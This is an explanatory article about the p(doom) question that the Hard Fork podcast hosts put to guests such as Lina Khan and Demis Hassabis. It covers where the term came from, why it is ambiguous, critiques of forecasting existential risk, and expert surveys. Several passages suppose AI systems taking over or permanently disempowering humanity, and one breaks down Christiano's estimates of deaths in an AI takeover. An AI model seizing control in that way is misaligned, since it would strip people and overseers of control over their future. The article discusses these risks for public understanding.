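# The p(doom) question on the Hard Fork podcast

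## What was Hard Fork, and what were its hosts asking?

The journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton hosted Hard Fork, a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times, from autumn 2022 until September 2026. For most of that time, the podcast's main subject was artificial intelligence. From 2023 they asked some guests for their "p(doom)", or their estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at about 15 percent. The question is short and leaves parts unstated, so the meaning of an answer depends a good deal on how the guest fills them in.

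### The show and its hosts

Roose and Newton pitched Hard Fork in 2021, when cryptocurrency was booming, and expected to cover an attempt to rebuild the internet on blockchains, as Newton recalled in *What was Hard Fork?* (2026), a column he wrote on the eve of the last episode. The New York Times released a trailer on September 27, 2022, and one of the first episodes covered the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks into the run, and the hosts shifted their focus to AI. They began regularly interviewing executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies, and by Newton's account asked them from the beginning how they planned to build their systems safely. Asking for a p(doom) was a blunter version of the same question. The hosts also interviewed academics, teachers, students and doctors, so some guests had no product to defend.

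Roose had been a columnist at the Times since 2017 (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*). Newton was for many years the Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, a technology news site. In October 2020 he founded Platformer, a newsletter about technology and democracy, which he kept writing alongside the podcast.

On July 27, 2025, *Hard Fork* ranked third among technology podcasts in the United States on Apple Podcasts and eighth on Spotify, and fourth on Apple's technology charts in Britain and Canada, according to My Podcast Data's *Hard Fork* page. These ranks compare the show with others in its category on one day and don't show how many people listened. Its first live show sold out a San Francisco concert hall in 2025, drawing nearly 700 people, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*. Time magazine named Hard Fork one of the 100 best podcasts of all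 time, according to Newton's personal website, *Casey Newton*. All of this suggests that the show is a leading one among people who follow technology, but it is weaker evidence about anyone else.

Both hosts had ties to companies the show covered, and they disclosed them to listeners. Before they interviewed Anthropic's chief product officer in The New York Times' *The A.I. Jobpocalypse + Building at Anthropic with Mike Krieger* (2025), Newton said that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, and Roose said that his employer was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. Newton wrote in Platformer's *Ethics policy* that his partner started at Anthropic as a software engineer in January 2025 and that the two became engaged in February 2026. They share a home and household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances, and Newton holds no individual stocks. He also wrote that his partner would not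 give him confidential information or act as a source.

The Times filed its lawsuit in December 2023, so neither tie existed when the hosts asked Khan the question that autumn. For later interviews, the ties could plausibly have affected which guests the hosts invited and how hard they pressed them, but are much less likely to have changed the number a guest gave.

### Why extinction was news in 2023

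Some specialists had worried for many years that AI could cause human extinction. By 2023, far more people were using AI, and those warning about it were far more senior.

ChatGPT gained a million users in five days and a hundred million monthly users within two months, as Halpern recounted in *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (2023). Google released a rival chatbot, and Microsoft built OpenAI's model into its search engine, Bing. In February 2023 Roose published a long conversation with an erratic early version of the Bing chatbot. Newton credits that exchange with bringing AI safety into the mainstream. He may be generous because Roose is his co-host, but the conversation certainly drew wide attention, along with some ridicule. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model. Later that month more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter calling for a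 six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models. Elon Musk signed it, but few people at the leading AI companies did.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks, also signed. Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The third winner of that award, Yann LeCun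 of Meta, had not signed when Roose's report appeared.

Company leaders were now warning that a technology they were racing to build might kill everyone. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, described the letter to Roose as a "coming-out" for people who had voiced such fears only in private. Roose also reported that some skeptics thought the technology was too immature to threaten anyone's existence and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. He observed that researchers who predicted large disruptions sometimes did not explain how those disruptions would happen.

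Hendrycks and his colleagues deliberately kept the statement to 22 words, because a long list of proposals would have divided people who agreed on little beyond the general concern. Signing it therefore didn't commit anyone to a probability, a date or an account of how extinction would happen. Someone who thought the risk was one in a hundred could sign in good conscience, and so could someone who thought it was one in two. An interviewer who wanted to know which of these a guest believed had to ask for a number, which was already known as p(doom).

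### Where the term came from

In mathematical notation, P(X) stands for the probability of an event X. The term p(doom) replaces the event with a darkly comic word. Its earliest known use appears to be a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality whose members often discuss the dangers of AI. Tyler was commenting on an essay whose author likened Earth to a failed state, wondered whether other possible Earths had managed better, and suspected that a planet's survival would ultimately depend on whether its inhabitants built AI safely.

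For more than a decade the term remained shorthand among the forum's regulars and others like them, who call themselves rationalists, and among AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, as Hinton, Bengio and other prominent scientists began to speak publicly about the risk. Shorthand works fairly well between people who share a background and can ask each other what they mean, but less well among a wider public. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) urges people to give up the term altogether and says that many now use it for dangers that have nothing to do with AI, such as nuclear war and climate change.

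### Event, time horizon and condition

To compare two people's estimates, or to check one against what later happens, a listener needs to know which event the estimate is about, by when it must happen (the time horizon), and what, if anything, the person giving the estimate assumes (the condition).

The "doom" in p(doom) can refer to different events. *Taboo P(doom)*, a LessWrong post, separates extinction from disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. The two may take different measures to prevent, and there is no reason to start with the same estimate for both. One person can also give very different estimates for different outcomes. In an April 2023 essay, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, gave about a 20 percent chance to an AI takeover and about a 50 percent chance to the broader outcome that humanity would somehow have irreversibly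 ruined its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Either figure could be called his p(doom). A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* noted that the term can also suggest the probability that catastrophe is already inevitable, though speakers usually mean the probability that it will happen.

A person's answer depends on the time horizon. Someone who believes that AI has a constant 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would put the risk at about 2 percent over ten years and about 18 percent over a century. A listener who heard only those two numbers would take the second answer for pessimism, though both reflect the same belief. If the question gives no horizon, it covers the whole future, which is apparently how the podcaster Lex Fridman uses the term, according to King. People who agree about where AI is heading can also disagree about when it will get there. In the May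 2025 episode, Newton told Roose that they expected basically the same things from AI, but that Roose expected them imminently while Newton thought they would take several more years.

A condition enters when an estimate assumes that something else happens first. The usual one is that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The overall probability then breaks down like this:

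P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(doom if no AGI)

A guest might think there is a 50 percent chance of AGI within the period in question, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and almost no chance of an AI catastrophe otherwise. That guest could honestly answer "What's your p(doom)?" with either 10 percent, the overall estimate, or 20 percent, the estimate conditional on AGI. The gap between the two narrows as the guest becomes more confident that AGI will arrive within the period, and disappears if the guest is certain.

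Estimates also depend on what people do about the danger. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that the probability might be much lower under effective worldwide regulation than if nobody acts. The commenter thought that quoting a single figure makes the risk look fixed and encourages fatalism. That is a fair complaint about how people hear the number, though not quite an objection to the number itself, because an overall estimate can already include a guess about how governments and companies will respond. But listeners cannot tell whether it does. One guest may say 10 percent because the technology seems fairly safe, and another because it seems very dangerous but likely to provoke strict laws.

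In November 2023 the hosts explained p(doom) on the show as the "probability that AI will kill us all". This is narrower than the usual meaning of the term, because it excludes a world in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. It also leaves unclear whether AI "kills" people when a human uses it to design a lethal virus. The hosts did not specify a time horizon or any conditions to assume. Read literally, they were asking for the chance that AI ever kills everyone, whatever anyone does in the meantime. Probably few guests took the question that literally. They more likely had some period in mind, perhaps a decade or a lifetime, and may also have assumed the arrival of AGI, without mentioning either.

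Others have put the question more precisely in about as many words. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* defines p(doom) as the strength of someone's belief that a superintelligent AI will kill all humans "in the coming decades", which at least rules out the distant future. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in 2023 about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within the next 100 years. That wording sets a definite period and covers more of what people usually mean by doom.

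Roose and Newton were making a podcast for a general audience, and a definition with three clauses would have slowed the conversation down. King recommends describing the event exactly to people who understand probability and in ordinary language to people who do not. The hosts used ordinary language, but they were also asking for a probability, and a short follow-up such as "By when?" would have made the answers much easier to compare.

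## Which guests were asked, and what did they answer?

There is firm evidence that the hosts asked two guests for their p(doom). Lina Khan said about 15 percent, and Demis Hassabis declined to give a number. The hosts probably asked others too. When they asked Khan in November 2023, the earliest case on record, they introduced the question as one put to "many podcast guests".

| Guest | Role at the time | Date | What the hosts asked | Answer |
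|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lina Khan | Chair, Federal Trade Commission | November 2023 | Her p(doom), then whether she was at zero | "Maybe like 15%." |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | February 2024 | His p(doom) | Refused to give a number, but put the risk above zero |

### Lina Khan's 15 percent

Khan's agency enforces American competition and consumer protection law, and earlier in the interview she had said she was grateful that existential risk was not her job. In their last question, the hosts asked for her p(doom). Khan leaned towards thinking the risk was low. They asked whether she was at zero, and she replied, "Maybe like 15%."

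Without the follow-up, Khan might have said only that the risk was low and never given a number. Agreeing to zero would have meant ruling out a danger that hundreds of AI researchers and executives had publicly warned about that May, so she had a reason to go higher. But that doesn't explain why she chose 15 percent rather than 1 or 2. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just heard, so the mention of zero should, if anything, have lowered hers.

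Calling a 15 percent chance of catastrophe low is also odd, since it is close to the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. Khan may have meant low compared with the figures some AI researchers were giving. Or she may have picked a modest-sounding number without much thought, which seems more likely given her "maybe like" and her earlier remark about her job. The hosts had presented the question as routine, which made it easy to play along, and they asked it last, which left little room to discuss what she meant.

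### Guests with no confirmed answer

The hosts also interviewed several other obvious candidates for the question. They spoke to the company leaders Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2023 and 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI (2023 and 2025), Sundar Pichai of Google (2023 and 2026) and Satya Nadella of Microsoft (2026). They also interviewed the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2023), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2024 and 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), who has long warned that AI is likely to kill everyone. The table leaves these guests out because it is unconfirmed whether the hosts asked any of them for a p(doom).

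The episode descriptions don't show whether Dario Amodei or Dwarkesh Patel was asked for a p(doom). Amodei discussed why it is so difficult to build AI safely in The New York Times' *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023), and his hopes and fears for the next two years in the Times' *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025). Patel explained why he still thought AI would eventually benefit everyone in the Times' *The Tech Behind Signalgate + Dwarkesh Patel's "Scaling Era"*. A p(doom) question would have fitted easily into any of these conversations, but a short description could well omit it. All three episodes have transcripts, and a full search of them could add to the table.

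Some of these guests have well-known figures that come from elsewhere, or at least have no confirmed link to the show:

- **Amodei, 10 to 25 percent.** Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric. Here’s how to calculate your score* (2023) reported this range in December 2023. It therefore cannot have originated in his 2025 Hard Fork interview, though the 2023 interview came early enough.
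- **Yudkowsky, above 95 percent.** Fast Company reported this in the same article, about two years before his Hard Fork interview.
- **Kokotajlo, 70 to 80 percent.** Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* attributes this to a YouTube video from April 3, 2025, the same month as his second Hard Fork interview.

Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, gave a range of 5 to 50 percent, but nothing confirms that he gave it on the podcast. Wikipedia's source for the range is a column Roose wrote for the Times in December 2023.

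### The hosts' own estimates

Wikipedia's *P(doom)* page lists Newton's p(doom) as 5 percent and Roose's as 5 to 15 percent, without dating either. A March 2026 copy of the page cites the Fast Company article for Newton's figure and has no entry for Roose, whose figure was apparently added later.

They may have given these numbers on the show. In an episode released in December 2024, they reported on an AI conference where existential doom was a common concern, and they might naturally have compared estimates then. But no recording or transcript has been shown to contain either figure, so neither counts here as an estimate given on Hard Fork.

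## What can a guest's number tell us?

A guest's p(doom) shows roughly how worried that person is, or at least how worried they are willing to sound in public. It is much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody has a tested method for producing such numbers, and two people with the same view can give very different ones. Demis Hassabis made part of this argument when he refused to give a number.

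### Hassabis's refusal

Hard Fork's interview *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (February 2024) includes about four and a half minutes on p(doom). Hassabis pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about the danger. He took this as a sign that nobody knows, and said it was nonsense to put a probability on it. He was sure only that the risk was above zero, so he thought it was worth studying carefully long before AGI arrives. He hoped to have a better answer in five years, in early 2029.

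Disagreement among experts is a good reason to be uncertain, but people can express uncertainty as a probability. Hassabis could have given a wide range, as Dario Amodei did elsewhere with 10 to 25 percent. "Above zero" commits him to very little, since it fits both one in a million and nine in ten. He also said it was worth preparing even if the risk was small, but did not say what he would count as small.

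The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was the wrong way to handle probabilities in one's own head, but plausibly a smart one in public, given how people react to a p(doom). That seems right, since the head of an AI company who says 10 percent will make headlines for building something with a one-in-ten chance of ending the world, while one who says 0.1 percent will sound complacent. Mowshowitz was also disappointed that Hassabis cited the two scientists' disagreement without judging whose arguments were better, and doubted that he was being fully genuine. The refusal is therefore poor evidence of what Hassabis privately believed.

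The hosts interviewed Hassabis again in May 2025, in *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future*, but did not ask for his p(doom). They asked whether he was still as committed to safety as he had been a few years earlier. He said he was, and predicted that things would get "very serious" within two or three years, as AI agents became more capable.

Hassabis was much more forthcoming about when AGI would arrive, even though experts disagree about that too. He put most of the probability between five and ten years away. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had just said at the same conference that he expected AGI before 2030, slightly earlier than Hassabis did. So Hassabis has no general objection to giving probabilities for unprecedented events. He may think the evidence on timing is better. That view is defensible, because researchers can watch AI systems improve each year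 but have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

### Are the numbers more than guesses?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this difference in evidence into a full argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept forecasts of well-defined AI milestones, such as economic effects, but reject forecasts of extinction as a guide for governments.

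Forecasters usually start from similar past cases, as a car insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers. There are no such cases for AI catastrophe. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk, but that estimate would apply only to current technology.

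A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones. They can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large impacts, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop, so forecasters rely on their own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the results as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

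These judgments vary widely, even among people who have spent months on the question. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38 percent.

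One might still trust whoever has the best record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record can hide large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, though, the two forecasters differ on only 1 percent of events, and only slightly on those. With a floor of ε, and a standard scoring method called the logarithmic score, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is on the order of

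N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

This problem is worst for tiny probabilities. By the same formula, someone who never goes below 15 percent would need about 2,000 forecasts, which is a lot but feasible on a busy forecasting site. A record that long could show that someone says 15 percent about everything unlikely, but it could not show that skill at predicting elections, say, carries over to AI catastrophe.

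Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment within the AI safety community. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. But such reasons matter for a show that often interviewed AI executives, who have an obvious interest in sounding reassuring.

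A reader of the essay raised what is probably the best objection, that uncertainty about the risk undermines low estimates as well as high ones. If nobody can estimate the risk, a confident 0.01 percent is as unjustified as a confident 50 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they call restrictions on AI development unnecessary. But if the risk is unknown, policies should also hold up if it is high.

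A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let us see who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that. Narayanan co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a project that collects monthly AI forecasts from 339 experts.

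### Narayanan on the show

Narayanan appeared on Hard Fork's April 2025 episode *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT*. The hosts did not ask for his p(doom) and he did not offer one, but listeners learned a good deal about why he was less worried than many other guests.

He agreed that AI was quickly becoming more capable, and that AI itself might speed this up. But he said capability is different from power, which also depends on what people allow a system to do. He thought most companies would have commercial reasons not to deploy AI without supervision, and that laws could help, for example by banning AI systems from owning wealth. He thought making sure that very powerful systems share human values was a poor last line of defense, and said that if society reached the point where this was crucial, it had "already lost".

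Roose objected that competition was pushing companies the other way, and cited a report that OpenAI had cut the time it gave its safety testers. Narayanan said he was not confident that markets would solve the problem, and that military AI could be the "Achilles heel" of his whole framework. When he argued that freely available AI models and the internet could already help a bioterrorist, Newton called this "a bit glib", because future models might make the job much easier. Narayanan replied that a few extra steps would not stop a determined bioterrorist. By then, a listener knew which assumptions Narayanan's view depended on and where he thought it might fail, neither of which a figure of 1 percent would have conveyed.

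### Does the number help people talk about the risk?

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King objects to the term mostly because he thinks it makes people harder to persuade. Explicit probabilities sound strange to most people, and so does the idea that AI might kill everyone. King thinks that hearing both at once leads people to dismiss both. He would rather they first got used to probabilities about harmless things, such as a 60 percent chance of going to a party. He also thinks p(doom) has become a tribal badge, which makes people who worry about AI easier to mock as a group. One commenter replied that believing AI may well kill everyone is a far stronger badge than the term. That is probably true, so dropping the term might not help much.

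Another commenter argued that these guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which would make almost any answer compatible with almost any risk. That goes too far. The factor of ten makes more sense applied to the odds, as a reply in the same thread implied. Lina Khan's 15 percent is odds of 3 to 17. Multiplying those odds by ten gives a probability of about 64 percent, and dividing them by ten gives just under 2 percent. The range is huge, but it excludes a risk of practically zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses LeCun as its example of someone who puts the risk below 0.01 percent. Even allowing for errors this large, he and Khan would still disagree, which could plausibly affect which laws they supported.

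A more specific number is useful to people whose job is to prevent a particular disaster. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggests that anyone trying to prevent an AI takeover should have a rough probability for it. The commenter describes making separate estimates for different situations, depending, for example, on whether a responsible company has a three-year lead.

### How one view produces several numbers

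Paul Christiano's estimates from April 2023 show how much the choice of event matters. He put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent (about 50 percent when rounded), and the chance that most humans would die in that period at 20 percent. By "most" he meant more than half, so his figure for extinction would presumably be somewhat lower.

*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks these figures down. The 20 percent consists of 11 points for deaths in an AI takeover and 9 for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. The 46 percent consists of 22 points for takeover, whether or not most people die, the same 9 for other deaths, and 15 for other ways of ruining the future.

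The hosts defined p(doom) as the chance that AI kills us all. By that definition, Christiano might have said 11 percent or less, if he did not count deaths in a war fought with AI-designed weapons as killings by AI. He also warned that his numbers varied, and that he might say 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 percent on others.

Conditions can change the number as much as the choice of event can. Suppose Khan's 15 percent was an overall estimate, that AGI has a 50 percent chance of being built, and that it is the only route to catastrophe. Her estimate conditional on AGI would then be

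P(doom if AGI) = 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30

If she was already assuming AGI when she said 15 percent, and thought AGI was 50 percent likely, her overall estimate would be 7.5 percent. If 15 percent was her overall estimate, the risk she saw in AGI itself depends heavily on how likely she thought AGI was. An overall estimate of 15 percent implies that AGI would have about a 17 percent chance of causing doom if AGI is 90 percent likely, and a 75 percent chance if AGI is 20 percent likely.

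### How surveys compare

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking many people the same written question. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the researchers' mean answer for the next 100 years was 14.4 percent, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also cites. The median was 5 percent, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean above it. Khan's answer was close to the mean but three times the median.

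The survey also asked the question with no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Removing the one-century limit made little difference. Perhaps most respondents expected any catastrophe to come within a century, or perhaps they did not think much about the time frame.

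The number depends heavily on who is asked. In the 2026 study, people attending a public event at Harvard answered a similar question, and their mean before the event was 50.5 percent. They had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years later, with slightly different wording and ranges to choose from. Podcast guests are even less representative, because the hosts pick them one at a time. Expertise in building AI also doesn't guarantee an informed answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

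In May and June 2026, the organizers of the expert panel that Narayanan had helped introduce asked panelists for the chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports separate answers for slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

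| Source | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Fork, 2023 | Lina Khan | Her p(doom), with no period or condition given | About 15% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% for experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
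| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI disaster by 2100 that kills over 10% of people | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The 2026 figures are the most useful guide here to current expert opinion, but they are not p(doom) estimates. They include disasters that most people survive, and they leave out a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The figures also differ fivefold between the two scenarios, so a podcast guest's number could depend heavily on a condition the guest never mentions.

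The panel also collected written reasons. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. If a host asked, a guest could explain their view on that in a sentence or two.

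## Did the show bring p(doom) to a general audience?

The show appears to have done so only in part. Its clearest route to a wider public was a column Kevin Roose wrote for The New York Times in December 2023, which smaller outlets repeated and Wikipedia still cites. But other journalists had covered the term earlier, and nobody seems to have measured how many people learned it from Hard Fork. Much of the public apparently first heard of the idea when one researcher's estimate became major news in September 2026.

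### Roose's column

Roose published *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric* on December 6, 2023, a few weeks after he and Casey Newton asked Lina Khan for her p(doom). According to a summary by the media company Valuetainment, he wrote that the term had started as an inside joke among AI researchers online and that both critics and enthusiasts of AI now used it in everyday conversation. Wikipedia's article on p(doom) cites the column for the term's ambiguity and for the suggestion that people use it mainly to signal that they belong to a group that takes AI risk seriously. The column therefore seems to have given Times readers some criticism of the term as well as the term itself.

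Asking guests the question may well have given Roose the idea for the column. But he was writing about AI constantly and knew many of the people who used the term, so he could easily have written it without the podcast. The term was already spreading when he described it, so the column can explain how some newspaper readers learned it, but not how it became popular in Silicon Valley.

Contxto's *Silicon Valley's New Metric* gave a similar account to readers of Latin American start-up news. The term was by then 14 years old, but it was new to them. Valuetainment credited the Times, so its readers got Roose's account second hand and had no particular reason to know that he also put the question to guests on a podcast. Coverage in two small outlets shows that the column reached people beyond the Times's own readers, but it is little evidence of how widely the column spread.

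### How the numbers changed in repetition

Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates lists dozens of people in one column, which makes them easy to compare but can also mislead. Demis Hassabis appears there as ">0%", with a link to the Hard Fork recording in which he called it nonsense to put a probability on the risk. The entry is literally accurate, and a footnote adds that he thought the risk worth researching carefully. But next to the other percentages, his refusal to give a number looks like a very low estimate, close to the investor Marc Andreessen's 0 percent, even though Hassabis said nothing that rules out 50 percent.

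The table gives a p(doom) of 10 to 90 percent for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In the 2022 essay it cites, Karnofsky wrote that, supposing transformative AI arrived very soon, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90. He was criticizing other people's confidence, but the table presents the limits of what he found reasonable as his own estimate. The table also gives a range of about 5 to 50 percent for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and dates it May 2025. The source is a written interview from May 2011, so a reader could easily mistake the range for a view he held after ChatGPT's release.

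Newspapers had the same problem before Roose wrote his column. On May 3, 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A headline in The Independent the same day put the chance of "doom" at 50 percent and overstated his role by calling him "ChatGPT creator". The two numbers roughly match the narrower and broader outcomes, respectively, that Christiano had separated in his essay the previous week. A headline usually has room for one number, and the two publications chose different ones.

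### Other routes to the public

Australia's national broadcaster, ABC News, ran a feature on p(doom) in July 2023, four months before the earliest Hard Fork exchange on record. Yoshua Bengio told ABC that his estimate was about 20 percent. He saw a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50 percent chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two figures multiply to more than 25 percent, so he must have adjusted for something else. Still, ABC told its readers more about how Bengio reached his number than Hard Fork told its listeners about Khan's.

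The New Yorker published Andrew Marantz's *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* in March 2024. The Spectator explained the question to its readers and called it "pseudo-scientific." In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman discussed p(doom) with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). Fridman put his own at about 10 percent.

Doom Debates, an interview show hosted by Liron Shapira, is built around the p(doom) question. Its jingle repeats "What's your P(Doom)?", and the segment's title includes a trademark sign. At least four of the estimates in Wikipedia's table come from Doom Debates, which is more than come from Hard Fork, though this is a crude measure of what each show has added to the public record.

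Shapira also has time for the follow-up questions that Roose and Newton skipped with Khan. In *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, he asked Mostaque, the former head of the image-generation company Stability AI, to explain his figure, when he had first arrived at it, and when he expected AGI. Mostaque mainly justified the figure by calling the outcomes "binary", which explains why he sees little middle ground but not why he thinks the two extremes are equally likely.

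Shapira's aims are different too. He asked Mostaque whether one of the most important things to do now was to "build common knowledge that P(Doom) is high", and Mostaque agreed. Roose and Newton never presented their question as part of a campaign. They probably also reached more people who did not already think the subject was important, since most viewers of a show called Doom Debates choose it for its subject.

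The podcast's effect is very hard to isolate because people could have come across the term in many places at the time. No search-trend data appear to separate the podcast from these other sources. A jump in searches for "p(doom)" in December 2023 would be hard to interpret, because it could have come from readers of Roose's column who had never heard the podcast. A survey asking people whether they knew the term and where they first heard it would be more useful.

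The audience figures don't help much either. Newton recalled that "the more we talked about AI, the more people listened", which is good evidence that listeners wanted to hear about AI, but not that they remembered, or even noticed, a question that came up at the end of some interviews.

Public interest in the subject also did not grow steadily. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published in March 2026, described 2023 as a peak, after which people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world. That is an exaggeration, since much of the coverage above is from after 2023. But if it is even roughly right about the public mood, then most of the people who kept discussing p(doom) already followed AI.

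### P(Dyson sphere)

By December 2024 the hosts could joke about the phrase in an episode title, "What's Your P(Dyson Sphere)?", which is funny only to someone who knows the original question. A Dyson sphere is an imagined swarm of solar collectors around the sun that would capture all of its energy. Casey Newton had not known what the term meant, and people at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, had made fun of him for it.

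Attendees at the conference pinned their predictions for various milestones to a poster of timelines. Roose was surprised by how many of them expected a Dyson sphere in the 2030s or 2040s. He also met someone who had stopped saving for retirement because they thought money would mean nothing after AGI. That decision is better evidence of sincere belief than a number given on a podcast, since the person will have less money in retirement if they are wrong.

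On Hard Fork, Roose said he respected people who had warned about AI for years, but thought they had a "messaging problem" and a "big task of persuasion". Some had worried about GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless, and then about its successors. Most people could see scams and deepfakes, but nothing existential, and Roose thought they would eventually tune out the warnings. He wanted safety advocates to present better evidence and also suggested, half seriously, a really good science fiction film.

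Roose thought the jargon was a problem too. He said a mainstream audience brought to the conference would wonder what anyone there was talking about. His examples were Dyson spheres and "paperclip maximizers", a term from a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal regardless of the harm. P(doom) is also jargon. The hosts explained it when they asked Khan about it, but a year later they used it in a title without an explanation.

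Newton's main impression was that the rest of the world did not know how deeply many people building AI believed a profound transformation was near. He said this two years into the AI boom, after spending much of that time telling the public about it. He left the conference taking AI more seriously, and said that until then he had not fully committed to the idea that superintelligence might arrive within about five years. Regular listeners had presumably absorbed less of this thinking than he had.

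### When a number made the news

On September 8, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10 percent. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported more than 110 million views for Coxon's post, and described p(doom) as an "esoteric debate" that millions of people had just discovered. A view count doesn't measure how many people saw a post, and journalists tend to play up what is new. Even so, the description suggests that the general public had not already picked up the term from a popular podcast.

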